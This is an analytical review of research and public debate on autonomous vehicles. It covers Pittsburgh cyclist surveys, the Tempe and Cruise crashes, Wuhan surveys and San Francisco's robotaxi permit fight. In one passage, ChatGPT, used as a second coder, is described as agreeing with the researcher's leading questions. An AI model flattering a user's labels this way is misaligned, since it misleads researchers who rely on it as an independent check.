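Companies, officials and some researchers often attribute public worry to a lack of knowledge. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* states the reasoning that information reduces perceived risk by resolving uncertainty, and so leads to acceptance. Researchers who study public attitudes to science call this the knowledge deficit model. If it is right, teaching people about AVs should make them worry less, and experts should worry least.

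Comparing experts with the public is a poor test of the deficit model, because the two groups differ in more than knowledge. Many experts have careers that depend on AVs, and Liu and colleagues accept that specialists may be too close to the subject to judge it neutrally. Expert opinion may also change with new information or a new turn in the academic debate, which is why Kroesen (2023) questioned a group of experts about AVs at several points in time. The sceptical minority among the 11 Queensland experts counts somewhat against the deficit model, but it could be a single person.

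The most direct test comes from China, where Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,112 adults in five studies for *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles*. They distinguished between what people know and what they think they know. In one study, 915 people answered ten factual questions about AVs and rated their own understanding. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported AVs and how willing they were to ride in one or buy one.

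People who knew more were slightly more supportive. Supporters of AVs got an average of 5.33 of the ten questions right, and opponents got 4.92. Each additional correct answer went with a rise of 0.073 points in support on the seven-point scale. At that rate, someone who got all ten right would be only about 0.7 points more supportive than someone who got none. Differences in factual knowledge accounted for about 1% of the variation in support, as did general scientific literacy, which Tan and colleagues tested in a different sample of 1,037 people.

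How much people thought they knew explained more of the variation in support, about 5% in one study and 10% in the other. Both shares are modest, and feeling informed could be a result of support as well as a cause. People who like AVs may read about them and come to feel well informed, while people who find them alarming may avoid the subject.

Two experiments partly separated cause from effect. In the first, 357 people rated their support for AVs, took the factual test, saw their scores, and then rated their understanding and support again. Seeing the score was meant to change how much people felt they knew without teaching them anything about AVs. In the second, 808 people read three paragraphs about the history, definition and regulation of AVs and answered questions about them. Tan and colleagues conclude that both a greater sense of understanding and new factual knowledge may increase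 support.

The first experiment is odd evidence for the deficit model because it gave people no new facts about the cars and linked their support to how well informed they felt. Both experiments also compared people's answers with those they had given a few minutes earlier, and the paper describes no comparison group that read about something else. Some participants may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. It is also unknown whether the effect would survive news of a crash.

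The samples already favored AVs. In a further study of 995 people, 64.5% supported the idea of riding in an AV themselves and 63.1% supported AVs driving on the open road. About 57% of this sample were under 30, and the online respondents came through a crowdsourcing platform run by Baidu, the company behind Apollo Go. The levels of support are therefore a poor guide to Chinese opinion, though the link between knowledge and support could still hold.

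Tan and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that people who know more about AVs are more positive about them, while others found that they are more negative. The American polls, including Pew's 2021 survey and JD Power's confidence index, are just as mixed.

Psychologists who study risk can explain why knowledge has so little effect. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review of this research, lists knowledge as one of several influences on how risky something seems to the public. The others are familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe and whether the risks fall fairly. Learning how lidar works doesn't let a passenger brake, or change the fact that pedestrians bear some of the risk while passengers get the ride. A well-informed person could reasonably object on either ground.

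Free-text survey answers support this reading. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses what 4,860 British and 1,890 American respondents wrote about their first thoughts on self-driving vehicles and why developers should or should not build them. Safety came up most, more often as a concern than as a hope. Many respondents also described the relationship between the cars and other road users differently from how developers do. The paper rejects the usual approach of trying to educate people out of such views, and recommends treating them as "social intelligence" that could help to build better transport. *Rejecting acceptance* makes a related objection to public engagement meant to move people from awareness to acceptance and then adoption. It argues that this model treats people as future users of a product and neglects their role as citizens, who might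 want a say in whether and how the cars arrive.

Cass, Brown and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that the public's priorities for AVs differ from those of policy-makers and developers. Better information may not bring these priorities closer, because an engineer and a resident can agree on how often a robotaxi blocks a road and still disagree about whether the service is worth it.

Ignorance explains some worry. People who think a robotaxi is the same as a Tesla with driver assistance are afraid of the wrong thing, and a clear explanation would help them. But when people don't know how vehicle data is handled, it is often because companies haven't told them. For *Benchmarking Consumer Data and Privacy Knowledge in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Barber and Furnell surveyed 168 people from 14 countries, ran a focus group and examined manufacturers' privacy information, which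 they judged insufficient. Education can't teach people how long an operator keeps its street video if the operator doesn't disclose it.

Deliberative research would be a fairer test than a quiz because participants learn about the subject, hear different viewpoints and discuss trade-offs before giving an opinion. The British government has used it for *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a study of the legal requirement that AVs in Britain be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

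Experts could also learn from the public. Shergold and Parkhurst, who ran focus groups and online discussions around Bristol, write that debate about how AVs should behave in traffic has been confined to experts and focused on what the technology can do. The public has had very little say in what sharing the road will mean for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Someone who cycles to work every day knows a good deal about how close cars pass and which drivers are likely to turn across her, and a test of AV definitions wouldn't measure any of that knowledge.

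## Cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh, 2017 and 2019

Pittsburgh's cyclists and pedestrians shared the streets with AVs years before most Americans had seen one. Uber began picking up passengers there in September 2016, in self-driving test cars with a person behind the wheel, and other companies, including Argo AI, soon began testing there too. BikePGH, a local charity that campaigns for cycling and walking, began to get complaints about the cars from people who had nowhere else to send them. It ran surveys in early 2017 and in 2019.

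BikePGH emailed the questionnaire for its *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) to its 2,900 donor-members, and 321 replied. It then opened the questionnaire to the public and received another 798 responses. BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) covers 795 people, nearly half of them members, recruited through the group's website, email list and news articles.

Respondents rated how safe they felt sharing the road with AVs on a typical day, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe), and did the same for human-driven cars. They also said whether they had encountered an AV while walking or cycling, whether they approved of Pittsburgh as a "proving ground", and what rules they thought AV companies should follow.

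### Safer beside AVs than beside drivers

Both surveys found that people felt safer beside AVs than beside human drivers. *Does non-motorists' safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* (Ogungbire and Pulugurtha, 2023) reports the 2019 answers of the 726 people who completed the questionnaire. The figures below are calculated from its counts.

| Rating | Beside AVs | Beside human-driven cars |
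| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (very safe) | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 32% | 14% |
| 3 | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 8% | 29% |
| 1 (very unsafe) | 7% | 9% |

The average rating was 3.7 for AVs and 2.7 for human-driven cars. Much of that gap comes from respondents' low trust in human drivers, as BikePGH suspected. In the 2017 comments, people praised the AVs for keeping to the speed limit, using turn signals and stopping before the crosswalk, all of which the law already requires of all drivers. One respondent said that signalling alone set the AVs apart.

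The complaints were fewer but more specific. Some cyclists said an AV had passed them with less than the four feet of space that Pennsylvania law requires, and one put the gap at six inches. Pedestrians described cars that did not stop for them at crosswalks without traffic lights. The most serious report came from a cyclist on Penn Avenue who felt an AV's side mirror hit them. The person in the car would not roll down the window, and Uber denied that it happened.

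Other people reported no incident but were still uneasy. They could not make eye contact, which San Franciscans later complained about too, and they could not tell whether the software or the person was driving. One wrote that the car followed a logic that was "by definition not human". Another had spent years learning what aggressive drivers do and found the cars so cautious that they were hard to predict.

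On Railroad Street, which cyclists use to avoid a busier road, a car can obey the rules and still cause trouble. Two sets of train tracks cross the street at a sharp angle. A bicycle wheel can slip into the groove beside a rail, so riders swing out to cross the tracks as close to a right angle as they can. Drivers who see a front wheel turn there often hang back. In 2019, a few riders said that Argo's cars had not slowed or had passed them without leaving room for this manoeuvre. Cyclists also crash on these tracks with no car nearby. A handful of comments is not enough to show that AVs did worse there than human drivers, but software still has to learn local habits like this one street by street.

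### Who answered

The samples were not random. Only 11% of the cycling group's members who got the 2017 email replied, and the other respondents in both years chose to take part. In 2017 members were less critical of AVs than the public respondents, although one would expect a cycling group's members to be more critical. About 10% of members disapproved of using Pittsburgh as a test site, compared with 16% to 20% of the public respondents. In 2019 members were also no more likely than others to say that a fatal crash had worsened their opinion of AVs.

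A bias against human drivers is more likely. Many people join a cycling group because cars frighten them, and they may rate human drivers lower than the average resident would. The same people rated both kinds of vehicle, so a generally nervous or bold sample would shift both scores together, whereas a bias against human drivers would lower only the drivers' score and make AVs look better by comparison.

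Asadi-Shekari, Saadi and Cools (2022), in *Applying Machine Learning to Explore Feelings about Sharing the Road*, point out other weaknesses in the 2019 survey. It had no question about gender, only about 4% of respondents were aged 18 to 24, and an interest group wrote the questions. The missing gender data matters because women are much less comfortable than men with the idea of sharing the road with AVs, as Pew found in 2021. If most respondents were men, as most American cyclists are, the results probably overstate how comfortable people are with AVs. Also, 94% of respondents had a car in the household, so the survey provides little information about people who walk because they can't afford to drive.

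### What changed in two years

Between 2017 and 2019, the share of respondents who had encountered an AV while cycling rose from 35% to 53%, and the share who had done so on foot rose from 46% to 61%. Complaints about close passes became rare, and many people called their encounters "unremarkable". People felt slightly safer beside AVs than they had in 2017, and slightly less safe beside human drivers. Support for testing in the city stayed at about 70%, with 19% against.

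BikePGH suggested that the technology or the people supervising it had improved, that residents had got used to the cars, or that fewer incidents had happened. Changes in the sample and in the cars are also possible explanations. Members made up 29% of the sample in 2017 and nearly half in 2019, but they differed so little from non-members that this could have shifted disapproval by only about two points. Uber stopped testing on public roads for much of 2018, so most of the later encounters were with Argo's cars, which the company chose to limit to 25 mph in the city. Some respondents may have felt safer in 2019 because the cars were slower.

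The rise in encounters may be a better test of whether familiarity reduces fear than robotaxi rides are, because cyclists don't choose to meet an AV the way passengers choose to book one. Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, found in the 2017 data that people who had dealt with AVs viewed them more positively, but the effect on support for testing was small. Among members, experience made no difference to disapproval. Among the public, 16% of those who had cycled beside an AV disapproved, compared with 20% of those who had not, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of a few hundred. Eric Boerer, who ran the surveys, still thought that contact explained why Pittsburghers were calmer than the rest of the country, according to TribLive's *Pittsburgh residents dont fear driverless vehicles survey says*.

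### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its prediction of her path changed each time. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had switched off the computer's emergency braking to prevent erratic stops and relied on the employee to step in. The employee was looking down and braked too late. Uber suspended its road tests, including those in Pittsburgh.

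The 2019 survey described Herzberg's death in a sentence and asked how "this event and its outcome" had changed people's opinion about sharing the road with AVs. About 60% reported no change, 37% a more negative opinion and 3% a more positive one. In the comments, many people were angry at Uber and how it had behaved, and some were still hopeful about the technology. One respondent objected that the car had noticed Herzberg and done nothing, which is close to what the investigators found. Others thought that someone had darkened the video of the crash to make her look invisible, and blamed Uber for releasing it, although the Tempe police had published it.

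The 37% doesn't measure how far opinion fell, because people are poor judges of why they hold a view, and a question that opens with a death prompts them to say it affected them. Perceived safety rose slightly between the two surveys, a period that included the crash. The crash may still have had an effect, since different people answered each survey and any drop may have faded in the ten months or so before the second. AAA's national fear figure jumped soon after the crash, which suggests a real shock.

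Ogungbire and Pulugurtha compared the 263 people whom the crash had made more negative about AVs with the 442 whose views had not changed. They left out the 21 who had become more positive because there were too few to analyse. In the raw counts, 77% of the unchanged group felt safe beside AVs (a rating of 4 or 5) and 6% felt unsafe. In the more negative group, 36% felt safe and 30% felt unsafe. Even so, the more negative group gave AVs a slightly higher average rating than human drivers, 3.0 against 2.7.

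The researchers then fitted an ordered logit model for each group. This statistical method, used for answers on a ranked scale, estimates how much each of a person's other answers raises or lowers their odds of giving a higher rating, with the remaining answers held fixed. A further version let these effects vary from person to person. In the group put off by the crash, people who approved of testing in Pittsburgh had about 117 times the odds of giving a higher safety rating as people who disapproved. People who expected traffic injuries to get much better with AVs had about 132 times the odds of people who expected them to get much worse. In the unchanged group, people who knew the technology fairly well also tended to feel safer, and people who wanted a human driver in school zones tended to feel less safe.

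Odds that large arise mostly because the questions overlap. Someone who thinks AVs will injure more people will naturally feel unsafe beside one and want the tests to stop, so the model is close to predicting an attitude from itself. Some of the odds in the unchanged group run into the millions because only six people in it expected injuries to get much worse. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha also conclude that positive information could offset the effect of news like the Tempe crash. Their data can't support that, since respondents received no information and answered the survey only once.

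Asadi-Shekari and colleagues reached similar findings with a different method. They trained a machine-learning model to predict which respondents fully approved of testing in the city. Using only four answers, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with about 53% for guessing that nobody approved. Those answers covered the expected effect on injuries, perceived safety beside AVs, the effect of Herzberg's death and the view on a 25 mph limit. How closely people followed the news and how well they knew the technology added little.

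### What companies should have to disclose

The 2019 survey asked whether companies should have to give the authorities three kinds of information: non-personal trip data, such as the number of trips, miles driven and pick-up and drop-off points; data on what the cars could and couldn't do and how they performed on real roads; and reports of every safety-related incident, even when the law didn't require a police report. It also asked about three limits on testing. The table gives the share who said yes, again from the 726 complete responses.

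| Should companies have to do this? | Everyone | Put off by the Tempe crash | Opinion unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report all safety incidents | 85% | 96% | 79% |
| Disclose limitations and performance | 85% | 94% | 80% |
| Share non-personal trip data | 75% | 84% | 70% |
| Drive manually in active school zones | 49% | 67% | 40% |
| Cap self-driving at 25 mph | 38% | 59% | 27% |
| Keep two employees in each car | 34% | 52% | 25% |

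Support for disclosure was strong in both groups, but support for the limits depended heavily on how people had reacted to the Tempe crash. Many respondents saw disclosure as a fair exchange for using city streets as a free laboratory. BikePGH told the city to require the 25 mph cap and two staff in every car (Blazina 2019), although more respondents opposed the two-person rule than supported it. BikePGH's demand for a way to record close calls had a much stronger basis in the survey.

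People who opposed compulsory disclosure felt safer beside AVs than people who supported it. For instance, opponents of compulsory disclosure of performance data gave an average safety rating of 4.4, compared with 3.6 among supporters. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha interpret opposition to disclosure as a sign of belief in the companies' competence, and conclude that people who trust the companies feel safer on the road. But a person can think a company is competent and still want it to report its mistakes, as most people do with airlines. Even among those who felt very safe, 73% wanted companies to report every incident.

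The Pittsburgh results are good evidence that people who share the road with autonomous vehicles want safety data to reach the authorities, but they have little to do with the privacy of passers-by. Respondents were not asked about the cars' cameras, so it is unclear how they would have felt about the companies handing over street video. The question on trips described the data as non-personal, although times and places can identify people.

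### The dataset behind a 2025 reanalysis

*Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) describes a 2021 Pittsburgh survey that is not in the dataset it cites. The paper says that the city's transport department surveyed more than 1,200 cyclists and pedestrians between March and June that year, and that 52% were women. The dataset, BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, contains only the 2017 and 2019 surveys. Its file was last modified on 4 February 2021, before the supposed survey began.

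Bedekar's analysis almost certainly used the 2019 survey. Its tables add up to 787 people, of whom 26% are aged 25 to 34 and 21% are extremely familiar with the technology, the same shares that BikePGH reported for its 795 respondents in 2019. The gender split can't have come from that survey, which had no question about gender.

The paper also seems to misread two of the questions. It reports that people who follow AV news are more willing to share their trip data, but the question was whether manufacturers should have to share theirs. It also reports that people feel most comfortable where there is infrastructure for both cyclists and pedestrians. The answers behind that claim are combinations of yes, no and not sure, which match the questions about whether someone had met an AV while cycling and while walking, so the finding is probably about experience with AVs rather than infrastructure.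 The simple averages are still usable. Car owners who were extremely familiar with the technology rated their safety beside AVs at 4.0, and those not familiar at all rated it at 2.8.

### Whether cyclists look for a driver

Several Pittsburgh respondents said that they missed being able to see whether a driver had noticed them. In *Cyclists and autonomous vehicles at odds*, Gaio and Cugurullo (2022) argue that eye contact and hand signals reassure cyclists that a driver has understood them, and that trust could collapse if AVs offer nothing in return. They also say that software has trouble detecting bicycles, because bicycles are small, fast and varied, and training images have concentrated on cars. They worry more that cities, which once pushed cyclists aside to make room for cars, might do so again to suit the cars' sensors. BikePGH, by contrast, asks for more bike lanes, partly because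 AVs, like human drivers, cope better on streets that have them. Both could be right, depending on whether a lane gives cyclists space or keeps them off the rest of the road.

Gaio and Cugurullo argue mainly from history and other people's research. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), Berge, de Winter and colleagues tested whether cyclists look for a driver. On a closed path at a Dutch university, 37 cyclists wearing eye-tracking glasses rode past an approaching car eight times. In half of the passes, the driver wore a costume that made the seat look empty.

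During the first four passes, the riders didn't know that the car might be driverless. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 37 riders (30%) mentioned that nobody had been driving. Another 19 talked about a driver without saying that one was missing, and seven didn't mention a driver at all. The researchers then told the riders that the car sometimes drove itself and asked them to call out whether they could see a driver. They were right in 127 of 136 passes (93%).

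Cyclists can usually see an empty driver's seat, but most don't look for it until they have a reason to. Most judged the car by its speed and direction. When riders looked for the driver, they spent 45% of the last ten seconds before passing the car looking at it, up from 27%, and slowed down a little more. In a city where any car might be driverless, a cyclist who checks each one has less attention left for potholes and opening doors. That is a decent argument for marking the cars clearly, which most of the riders wanted and BikePGH had asked for in 2019.

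In the test, the car approached at about 10 km/h while guards kept everyone else off the path, and riders said they felt safe partly because it was so slow. Someone turning across fast traffic may need a driver's nod far more. The test also can't directly explain the unease in Pittsburgh, because people there could see a person in the seat but didn't know whether that person was driving.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Wuhan

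If cyclists and pedestrians think AVs are more dangerous than other cars, we would expect them to take fewer risks around AVs. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, asked people about this in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a commercial driverless taxi service. In September 2023 they surveyed 194 drivers and 223 people who mainly walked, cycled or took public transport. They did not separate cyclists from pedestrians, so their results don't show whether the two groups differ.

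Each person rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do something risky in front of a human-driven car and in front of an AV. Pedestrians and cyclists rated three situations, such as rushing over a crosswalk without signals as a vehicle approached fast. Drivers rated five, such as turning left across oncoming traffic as the light was about to change. The researchers then calculated an "average aggressiveness" score for each situation.

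| Group | Range of scores facing AVs | Range of scores facing human-driven cars | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 3.48 to 3.73 | 3.59 to 3.68 | Not statistically significant (p = 0.45) |
| Drivers | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.58 to 3.71 | Statistically significant (p = 0.04) |

He and colleagues conclude that both groups see AVs as the greater danger and act more cautiously around them, but the evidence for this is weak. Their score averages only the answers from 3 to 5, leaving out everyone who said that the behaviour was unlikely or only slightly likely. If 200 people said they would never run across the road and 23 said they very likely would, the score would be the maximum of 5. The score therefore doesn't measure how many people would take the risk, which is what a road planner needs to know. The p-values also match tests on a handful of scenario averages rather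 than the hundreds of individual answers, so the survey may contain a clearer result than the paper reports.

The plainer questions in the Wuhan survey are more useful. Of the drivers, pedestrians and cyclists together, 90% had some concern about AVs, but 69% were only slightly concerned and 5% were very concerned. In an emergency, 80% would rather have a human driver in control. Nearly half of the sample was under 26 and 87% had a degree, and young, educated people elsewhere tend to like AVs. The Pittsburgh respondents mostly preferred AVs, but they were comparing them with the drivers they met every day, while the Wuhan respondents were imagining an emergency.

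## San Francisco residents' objections to driverless taxis

The test cars in Pittsburgh had a person behind the wheel, but by the summer of 2023 San Franciscans were sharing their streets with hundreds of cars that had nobody in the driver's seat. Residents could object formally to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry paying passengers. The commission was deciding whether Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. More than 300 people sent in comments. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 in the companies' favour.

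### The commission's decision

Before the vote, both companies could give free driverless rides throughout the city at any time, and Cruise could charge for them in some areas between 10 pm and 6 am, according to a CPUC press release (2023). The vote therefore added few cars the next day, but fares would make it worth running many more, and city officials worried about that growth. At a hearing three days before the vote, Waymo said it had 250 cars in the city, and Cruise said it ran 300 at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023).

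Two state agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the car can drive safely and approves where and when it may do so, while the California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the commission approved Waymo's application because it was complete and the company's passenger safety plan was reasonable. The commission's 2020 rules set no performance standard that a company had to meet, so it could not reject an application solely because of the city's evidence of blocked buses, however extensive. The commission also declined to limit the fleet's size, hours or area, although it kept the power to suspend a permit.

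San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the buses and streetcars, led the city's objections. In their protest, SFMTA, the county transport authority and the Mayor's Office on Disability said they opposed a blanket approval that would let Waymo decide every later expansion, but did not oppose commercial service by the company. They wanted robotaxis kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, fleets expanded in steps, and public data on how often the cars stopped unexpectedly. The commission's staff ruled that these were policy objections and so not valid grounds for a protest.

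The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Axios' *Disability advocates push for robotaxi expansion* (2023) reported SFMTA's estimate that there had been 85 incidents involving Waymo and 261 involving Cruise between April 2022 and April 2023. The city admitted that it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less. The CPUC called the city's incident reports "anecdotes" and found them too weak to change the result. It had good reason to reject the city's estimate of Waymo's injury rate, which was based on about 1.9 million miles of driving. But nobody outside the companies could have produced better evidence on blocked streets, because the rules did not make companies report unplanned stops and the companies had filed much of their other operating data as confidential. The commission accepted that such stops were a hazard and began work on new reporting rules, but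 it voted without waiting for the data.

### Who argued on each side

The fire department made the most urgent complaint. In June 2023 its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said robotaxis had blocked streets, driven into incident scenes and got in the way of crews, as Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* reported. By August she had counted more than 50 such cases that year, according to KTVU's *SF fire chief says autonomous vehicles aren't ready for prime time*. Some had driven over fire hoses, as the City of San Francisco pointed out when it asked the commission to reconsider.

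Fifty cases in seven months is a small number for a department that answers tens of thousands of calls a year, and the figure doesn't include how long each delay lasted. But a delay at a fire can do far more harm than a delay in ordinary traffic. Nicholson granted that the cars don't drink or speed, but objected that the companies had no reason to fix the problem once they had their permits. At the hearing before the vote, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), a group of fire, police and transport officials, also raised concerns about training. A national survey of first responders by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that 82% had received no safety training about AVs.

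Waymo's application drew 38 letters of support, one protest and two letters of concern. The supporters included business associations, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the American Council of the Blind and a toy charity run by the firefighters' union. Disability advocates argued that robotaxis were safer than ordinary ride-hailing and gave passengers more independence.

Other disability groups disagreed. Disability Rights California had protested Cruise's application in 2021, as Cruise (2021) acknowledged in its reply, and the Mayor's Office on Disability joined the city's protest against Waymo. The disagreement probably reflects different needs. A blind passenger may gain a lot from a car that arrives without a driver, while someone who needs help with a seat belt or a wheelchair loses the driver who could give it. By June 2024, 18 leaders of disability organisations had signed *Joint Comments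 in Support of Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024), which backed a wider Waymo service.

Taxi drivers had the most to lose financially. Some wrote to the commission before the 2023 vote, and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance formally protested when Waymo applied to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. The commission approved that expansion in March 2024, after 81 responses in support (CPUC, 2024).

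The city asked the commission to suspend its August decision and rehear the case, arguing that the city would suffer serious harm (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Activist residents had found that putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet made it stop, and after the vote the group Safe Street Rebel promised "more cones" (Fortune, 2023).

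### How Nordhoff counted the complaints

In the preprint *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), Sina Nordhoff, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, analysed 325 comments (2,283 sentences) that members of the public sent to the commission between February 2020 and 13 August 2023. Most of the writers seemed to have encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers of other vehicles, and only a few had ridden in one.

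Nordhoff first read the comments and grouped the complaints into 15 themes. Each theme then got a list of keywords taken from the comments. The data privacy list, for example, included "surveillance", "cameras", "civil rights" and "oppose". A program counted a sentence towards a theme if it contained at least two words or phrases from that theme's list. Nordhoff also describes running a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, but the published counts follow the two-keyword rule.

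The rule misses a lot. The themes have 422 matches in total, so more than four in five sentences matched nothing. One resident complained that a Cruise car "ran a stop sign", but the sentence contains none of the keywords for illegal driving. That theme had no matches, although Nordhoff quotes five people who described illegal driving. The theme for people who thought the cars made streets safer had one match, although Nordhoff quotes eight such people.

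The keyword rule also makes false matches. A supporter of the cars complained that human drivers "ignore pedestrians in crosswalks". The rule counts this as an objection to robotaxis because "pedestrian" and "crosswalk" are both keywords for the theme about AVs failing to communicate.

The journal version, *Resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, dropped the keyword counts. Nordhoff (2024) instead counted 328 comments from 321 people by hand, with ChatGPT as a second reader, and sorted them into 29 themes, which completely changed the ranking of the complaints.

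| Complaint | Sentences matched by keywords (2023) | Mentions counted by hand (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict situations, such as near misses | 76 | 24 |
| Missing communication with other road users | 76 | 14 |
| Blocked traffic | 52 | 78 |
| Poor accessibility | 51 | 32 |
| Data privacy | 42 | 31 |
| Unpredictable driving | 26 | 16 |
| No say in the decision | 25 | 96 |
| Lost jobs | 19 | 25 |
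| Nobody held responsible | 16 | 46 |
| Illegal driving | 0 | 13 |

The 2023 and 2024 themes do not match exactly. In 2024 Nordhoff counted general statements that the cars were dangerous as a separate theme, with 80 mentions, which may explain much of the fall in conflict situations. Congestion also became a separate theme, with 42 mentions. But missing communication fell from joint first to near the bottom, and the lack of a say rose to the top. The 2023 ranking mainly reflects the keyword lists rather than what San Franciscans cared about most.

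The hand count is better, but it isn't precise either. Nordhoff's subtotals for the four main groups of themes don't match the table. When ChatGPT gave a comment a different label, Nordhoff replied that its choice was justified and asked whether the comment could also fit the original label. Chatbots usually say yes to such questions, so ChatGPT's agreement is a weak check on the original labels.

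Neither count can show how common a view was in the city, because the commenters chose to write and later ones could read earlier comments. One resident can also account for several mentions. The formal letters were overwhelmingly in favour, while the comments that Nordhoff quotes are mostly against. This difference reflects who uses each channel more than it reflects opinion in San Francisco. Nordhoff was studying resistance, and the 2024 version leaves out the benefits that people mentioned.

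### What the commenters described

The comments are more useful as descriptions of what happened on particular streets. One person timed a robotaxi that sat behind a fire engine in the middle of a junction for ten minutes before backing out. Passengers on the 44 bus waited 20 minutes behind a stalled car, then got off. An empty robotaxi blocked another bus with more than 20 people aboard. These complaints are about whether the taxis work in traffic, and they hold even if no one is hurt.

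Most reports of conflict were about crosswalks. People wrote that cars had crept towards them as they crossed, had turned without slowing or had made them jump out of the way. Others repeated secondhand accounts. Nobody checked these reports, and a pedestrian can't tell whether a car that comes close has failed to detect them or is about to brake.

The complaints about communication were often about eye contact, as in Pittsburgh, but a few people wanted to be able to shout at a driver who was about to hit them. A blind worker feared that a car would strike them and their guide dog. Nordhoff put this comment under communication, but eye contact would not help a blind pedestrian, who has to rely on the car detecting people.

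Cyclists disagreed about driverless taxis. One opposed them because cyclists rely on gestures and body language. Another, whom drivers had hit several times, felt much safer beside robotaxis because the cars stopped fully at stop signs and left plenty of room.

Some commenters raised privacy unprompted, which is stronger evidence of real concern than choosing it from a list in a poll. They objected to constant filming that they could not refuse, and some feared that the companies would pass video to the police. One worried about the prosecution of people seeking abortions. Privacy was mentioned 31 times among 321 people, so fewer than one commenter in ten raised it. The commenters already knew that the cars had cameras, so for most of them other problems probably mattered more, or at least came to mind sooner.

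The most common objection in the hand count was that nobody had asked residents for permission. Several called themselves guinea pigs for companies that would keep the profits. Safer cars or better privacy rules would not satisfy them. Some also distrusted the commission. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted for the permits, had been a lawyer at Cruise, and one commenter called his part in the decision corrupt. Reynolds said at the time that the commission did not yet have the data to compare AVs with human drivers, but that he believed in the technology's potential.

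### The Cruise crash

Cruise lost its permits within three months of the vote. On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

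A human driver caused the first impact, and few people could have avoided the second. But most drivers would have known that somebody was under the car and would not have moved it.

Cruise's account to the authorities damaged the company more than the crash did. Its early statements described the first impact but left out the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown the agency's staff the video only up to the robotaxi's first stop, while Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and had never pointed out the dragging.

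On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information. Under the commission's rules, this automatically suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

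The crash strengthened the case of people who had asked for more openness. Lack of transparency scored zero in the 2023 keyword count, although Nordhoff quotes five people who complained about it, including one who said the city had to rely on social media to learn what had gone wrong. In September, a few weeks before the crash, Bay Area members of Congress had also asked both companies for safety data, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. Sensor data worries bystanders, but it can also be the best evidence of what happened to a bystander in a crash. In October, the key video came from the robotaxi's own cameras, so regulators depended on the company to show it to them.

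Some complaints in the docket concern cars that no longer run. Many comments name Cruise, which has since left San Francisco, and the city had counted three times as many incidents for Cruise as for Waymo.

### Residents who meet the cars regularly

For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities with driverless cars. The researchers looked for people who regularly encountered the cars and paid them between $25 and $80 for an online interview of about 45 minutes. These people had not set out to complain, so they are a useful comparison with the docket, but they don't represent the public either. More than four in five of those who gave their education had a university degree, and seven came from a Reddit forum for people interested in self-driving cars. Some of the cars they described still had a safety operator.

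The researchers counted each theme once per person. The interviewees were more evenly divided than the commenters.

| Theme | People, out of 52 |
| --- | --- |
| Thought the cars brought safety benefits | 32 |
| Worried about the technology's safety | 30 |
| Had seen a car stuck or blocking traffic | 27 |
| Felt unsafe, or less safe than near human drivers | 25 |
| Could recall no unsafe encounter | 22 |
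| Felt safe, or safer than near human drivers | 20 |
| Became more cautious near the cars | 19 |
| Took advantage of the cars | 10 |
| Reported a near miss or collision | 8 |

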